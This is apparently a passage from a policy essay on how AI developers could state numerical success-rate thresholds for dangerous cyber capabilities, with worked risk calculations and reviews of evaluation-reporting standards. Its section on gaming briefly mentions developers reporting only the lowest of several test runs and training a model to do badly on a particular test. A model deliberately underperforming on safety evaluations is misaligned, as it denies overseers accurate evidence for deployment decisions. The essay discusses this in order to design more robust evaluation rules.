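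*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that can estimate much lower rates by approaching a rare event in stages. The method first finds the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, then searches similar prompts for even more extreme responses, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, five stages correspond to a probability of 1 in 100,000. In some cases the method needed only 200 evaluations.

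So far, Eshra and colleagues have tested the method on excessively long and repetitive responses, not on weapons or cyberattacks. Their estimates also changed considerably depending on which artificial set of prompts they used. They describe their figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as predictions of how often something will happen in real use. To use such a method for a safety threshold, a developer would first have to decide who it expects to misuse the model and what they are likely to ask.

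## Ways to state a rate, and the case against it

A developer can address an unstated success threshold in at least three ways. It can calculate a success rate from the harm it is willing to tolerate, choose a rate before testing, or keep its wording and publish enough results for readers to apply their own. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which leaves "can" undefined, is a good test case for all three.

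### Calculating a rate from tolerable harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might forbid an AI system from raising the likelihood of a very damaging cyberattack by more than a certain number of percentage points. They suggest a developer first set such a limit and then map how a model's abilities could lead to the harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

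The simplest map is the earlier formula for expected harm, with the attempts split into the number of attackers $N$ and the attempts each one makes in a year, $k$. Let $D$ be the damage per success and $T$ the most additional harm per year that the developer will tolerate. Then

$$T = N \times k \times p \times D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{T}{N \times k \times D}.$$

Suppose OpenAI would tolerate \$1 billion of additional damage a year, and expects 50 attackers to use the model against hardened systems, with ten attempts each and \$100 million of damage per success. It could then accept at most ten successes in 500 attempts, or 2%, and "can" would mean "succeeds in more than 2% of attempts". If attackers already succeed 1% of the time with other tools, the limit is 3%, because only the additional harm counts.

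The result changes a lot when one of these invented inputs changes tenfold.

| Change | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Tolerable harm of \$10 billion | 20% |
| 500 attackers | 0.2% |
| 100 attempts per attacker | 0.2% |
| Damage of \$1 billion per success | 0.2% |
| Damage of \$10 million per success | 20% |
| Damage of \$10 million per success and only 5 attackers | None: even 100% would be acceptable |

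A tenfold change in the required success rate can change whether a model crosses the threshold. Sol solved 4.5% of the tasks on Sandbox Bench and 15% on FrontierCyber, while Astra solved 45.5% and 38%. If these were success rates per attempt and the targets counted as hardened, both models would cross the threshold at a required rate of 2%, but only Astra would at 20%.

Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many attackers there are, how many attempts they would make or how much damage they would do. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the limit would probably be between 0.3% and 13%. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten, the range would be 0.04% to over 100%, which is too wide to be useful.

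The tolerable harm is chosen rather than estimated, and regulators choose very different levels. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly risk that various industries and countries accept for an event that kills 1,000 people. The accepted risk ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Making the \$1 billion limit stricter by the same factor of 100,000 would lower the acceptable success rate from 2% to 0.00002%. To show that a model's success rate was below that, testers would need to see it fail about 15 million times in a row.

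A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. For rocket launches, US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. OpenAI would also have to choose between separate and combined limits, because its Critical threshold covers both exploits and complete attacks. If the \$1 billion were split equally between the two, the limit for exploits would fall to 1%.

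Despite these problems, the calculation lets a developer compare thresholds that would otherwise have no common unit. Suppose OpenAI applied the same \$1 billion limit to novices making biological weapons, and assumed ten attempts a year, 1,000 deaths per success and a value of \$10 million per life. The limit would then allow a model to raise the novices' success rate by at most one percentage point. If OpenAI's staff thought that "meaningful" assistance began at 20 points, they would be tolerating 20 times as much expected harm from biological weapons as from cyberattacks, and would have to justify the difference.

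A company could also choose its inputs to get the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues worry about this incentive and suggest, among other remedies, that separate assessors estimate separate steps. In this example, one group could estimate the number of attackers and another the damage, without either seeing the resulting limit. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. That seems right here, because the limit could be anywhere from 0.3% to 13%.

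### Few published numbers to start from

Outside reviewers have asked developers for this kind of number, but they rarely propose one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from a group based at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends quantifying the likelihood and impact of each risk and adding a margin of safety. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, but it doesn't recommend definitive likelihoods or draw red lines itself, and it warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad range.

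*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more critical. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and finds that none states its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Eight companies score 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none scores above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

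The assessment gives OpenAI credit for one number, the requirement that AI self-improvement produce a generation's progress in a fifth of the usual time. That number describes a pace, so even the highest-scoring frameworks don't state how often a model has to succeed. The method also rewards a commitment for being present, regardless of its quality. A company could probably raise its score by adding an arbitrary 10% success rate to a threshold, which wouldn't make anyone safer unless the company could explain the choice.

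*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, defends capability thresholds as an effective compromise because developers can measure abilities more easily than risk. But it lists how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question. Without a success rate, it is hard to see how a developer could answer that question consistently.

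### Choosing the rate before testing

A developer can also pick a reasonable rate without deriving it from harm, as long as it does so before seeing any results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone involved should agree on a threshold while designing a test, because a dispute then does much less damage than one during the final assessment. It also argues that thresholds should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to a threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed them.

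Their worked example states a success rate, which none of the companies' cyber thresholds does. In the example, an official worries about software developers at power stations and similar sites, who know the systems but have no training in cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold if it can write code that spreads through such a site's network and causes damage "10% of the time", and testers can check this against the security products that those sites use.

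This is much clearer than "can", but Gekker and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10%, and they treat the number of runs as outside the scope of designing a test. The rate and the number of runs both matter here because an insider on a monitored network can't retry freely. If each failed attempt had a 50% chance of exposing the insider, a model with a 10% success rate would give them an 18% chance of succeeding before getting caught. The official might reasonably want a stricter or more lenient rate depending on how many such insiders there are.

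Gekker and colleagues work at Pattern Labs, which operates as Irregular, the firm that tested Astra and Sol. Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if developers give them more weight. Its *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how to apply a pre-set success rate, such as 10%, to a range of tasks. Testers run a model several times on tasks at each level of difficulty and plot its success rate against the level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses the pre-set rate. METR's time horizon works in much the same way, with task length as the measure of difficulty and 50% as the rate.

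Here are invented results for two models on tasks like those in OpenAI's threshold:

| Difficulty level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known flaw in an unprotected program | 99% | 97% |
| 2. Known flaw in a protected program | 75% | 70% |
| 3. Unknown flaw in an ordinary program | 40% | 35% |
| 4. Unknown flaw in a hardened program | 12% | 8% |
| 5. Several unknown flaws in a hardened system | 1% | 0% |

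At a pre-set rate of 10%, Model A reaches level 4 and Model B only level 3. Both reach level 4 at 5% and level 2 at 50%. The gap at 10% is less impressive than it looks, because testers would need about 880 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 8%. Linear interpolation between the levels gives 4.2 for Model A and 3.9 for Model B, which is a fairer comparison than a gap of a whole level.

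The main benefit for OpenAI would be that the difficulty level defines "hardened" and the pre-set rate defines "can". OpenAI could write that a model is Critical if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts at level 4, and give examples of the programs at that level. It would then need enough runs at that level to test for that rate. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in FrontierCyber's hardest category. If it had one attempt at each, it failed seven times in a row, and ruling out a 10% success rate would take 29 straight failures.

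The method could also handle attacks that need several abilities. Irregular points out that a threat is usually possible through different combinations of abilities, and that a model poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one of them. A developer could therefore set a separate rate for each ability. For example, the rate could be lower for writing exploits in private than for staying undetected on a live network.

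Choosing a rate in advance stops a developer from picking the most convenient one later, but the chosen rate may still not be sensible. Anthropic, for example, set a cut-off of fivefold uplift that was impossible to reach. A developer should therefore be free to correct a cut-off, as long as it publishes the change and the reason before it tests the next model.

### Publishing enough results for any reading

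A developer that isn't willing to choose a rate can still report its results in enough detail for others to apply one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but not trials with human participants. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

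To meet the standard in full, a developer has to report, among other things:

- which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before or after the test;
- how it sampled the model's answers, for example by taking the best of several;
- the limits on time or tokens;
- the mean or maximum score, with a reason for the choice;
- a confidence interval and the number of runs.

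The cyber section of OpenAI's Astra card would fall short on several of these points, including the cut-offs and, for some tests, the number of attempts.

However, even full compliance might not give readers enough information to apply every reading of "can". McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to show how results were distributed across all runs, but require only summary figures. The invented model in the previous section succeeded in 24 of 200 runs on 20 challenges, so its mean is 12%. That mean is consistent with solving anywhere from 3 challenges to all 20 at least once, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had reached the cut-off of half. A one-line list of successes per challenge would show whether it had. With the cost of each run, the list would also show roughly what a success costs an attacker.

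The standard has a related weakness in how it treats retries. McCaslin and colleagues include a made-up table as a model of good reporting. In it, a system averages 47.3% under normal conditions, 52.6% with better tools, and 63.7% with better tools, a larger budget, and the best of five answers counted. The budget and the number of attempts change together, so readers can't tell how much of the last 11 points came from retrying, which wouldn't help an attacker who can't check the answers.

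*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None stated concrete conditions that would have required the company to abandon its conclusion about the model. Anthropic published cut-offs, but only for individual tests.

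The companies also left out different things. All three used a version of the same virology test, but only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and only Google's omitted human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favours the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. The added scores make Google's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous weapons capabilities less obvious than it looked in the report, though they don't contradict it.

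The virology test also shows that a scoring format can hide a difference between models. When OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, when it probably was.

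All three reports came out before the standard, so the review doesn't test compliance with it. The reviewers also helped write the standard, but they invited each company's safety team to object before finalising their assessments. Encouragingly, 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison were already met, in part or in full, by at least one report, so most of the missing information is of a kind that at least one competitor has published.

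### Objections to a number in the threshold

The most practical objection is that tests go out of date faster than policies. Google has already retired its older cyber challenges. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test can't measure any further improvement, and a threshold such as "60% on ExploitBench" would soon have been out of date. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance partly because tests become outdated so quickly.

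But a success rate can be stated without naming a test. "An even chance of a working exploit within 20 attempts" describes what an attacker can expect, and it will mean the same thing in five years. The tasks and cut-offs can go in a dated annex, which the developer updates before each round of testing. Gekker and colleagues recommend estimating in advance how long a set of tests will remain useful, which would help the developer plan when to prepare the next annex. If the new tasks are harder, the same cut-off becomes stricter, so the developer would also have to run an older model on them for comparison. None of this is a reason to leave numbers out of a test report, since a report describes one model on one date.

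Critics can also object that a proxy score is not a real-world success rate. Suppose a model succeeds on real hardened systems at between a tenth and a half of its rate on a test. A real-world limit of 2% then corresponds to a test score of anywhere from 4% to 20%, and a model that scores 10% could be on either side. This is a good reason not to copy a test's cut-off into the threshold, but a weaker reason to have no rate at all, because OpenAI's staff still had to decide whether 45.5% on Sandbox Bench was high enough. They must have made some assumption about how the test relates to real attacks, and outsiders can't examine it without a stated rate. The objection matters little in a test report, because a score of 45.5% is accurate whatever it implies about power stations, as long as the report describes the task.

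### Gaming, secrecy and uncertain inputs

If a threshold is published as a number, developers can aim just below it. Vehicle emissions limits are numerical, and McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests as a warning. A developer might not need to cheat. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it succeeds in at least 10% of 20 runs. A model with a true success rate of 12% would score below the threshold 29% of the time. If the developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below the threshold 64% of the time.

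A better decision rule removes much of this incentive. If a model counts as under the threshold only when the upper end of its 95% interval is below 10%, even 20 failures in 20 attempts aren't enough for it to qualify, so careless testing works against the developer. The rule wouldn't stop a developer from using weak prompts or training a model to do badly on a particular test, and outside testers protect better against that. But vague wording is even easier to exploit, because a developer can pick the convenient reading after the test. A test report without a cut-off gives developers less to aim at, although they might still prefer a low score.

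The worry that numbers could help attackers applies more to test reports than to thresholds. Stating that 10% is too high reveals nothing about any particular model, but detailed results might show attackers which kinds of target a model is best at breaking into. Anthropic already keeps some of its biological results confidential.

For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body about what it saw. The body's officials could apply any reading of the threshold, though the public couldn't. In many cases a developer could also publish the counts without describing the tasks. An entry such as "challenge 7: six successes in ten runs" would let readers calculate a score under any rule, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use it.

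The hardest objection to answer is that the inputs are too uncertain to justify any particular rate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that nuclear engineers can often rely on records of component failures, whereas numerical estimates of AI risk often come from consulting experts. Readers might assume that a figure of 2% had been measured. Setting a rate is also ethically difficult, because any rate derived from harm implies a view on how many deaths are acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide that.

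This is a strong argument against a precise figure, but a rough figure can still be useful. Even the range from 0.3% to 13% would rule out reading "can" as "usually does it", a reading that would allow a model to succeed 40% of the time without crossing the threshold. A developer could publish the range with its inputs, choose a rate near the lower end as a precaution, and state that this is a choice. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make such decisions implicitly whenever they develop or release a model.

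Uncertainty about attackers and damage doesn't affect a test report, because testers can count successes without estimating either. A developer that accepted all of these objections could still publish how many attempts its model had at each task and how many succeeded, without describing the tasks if necessary.
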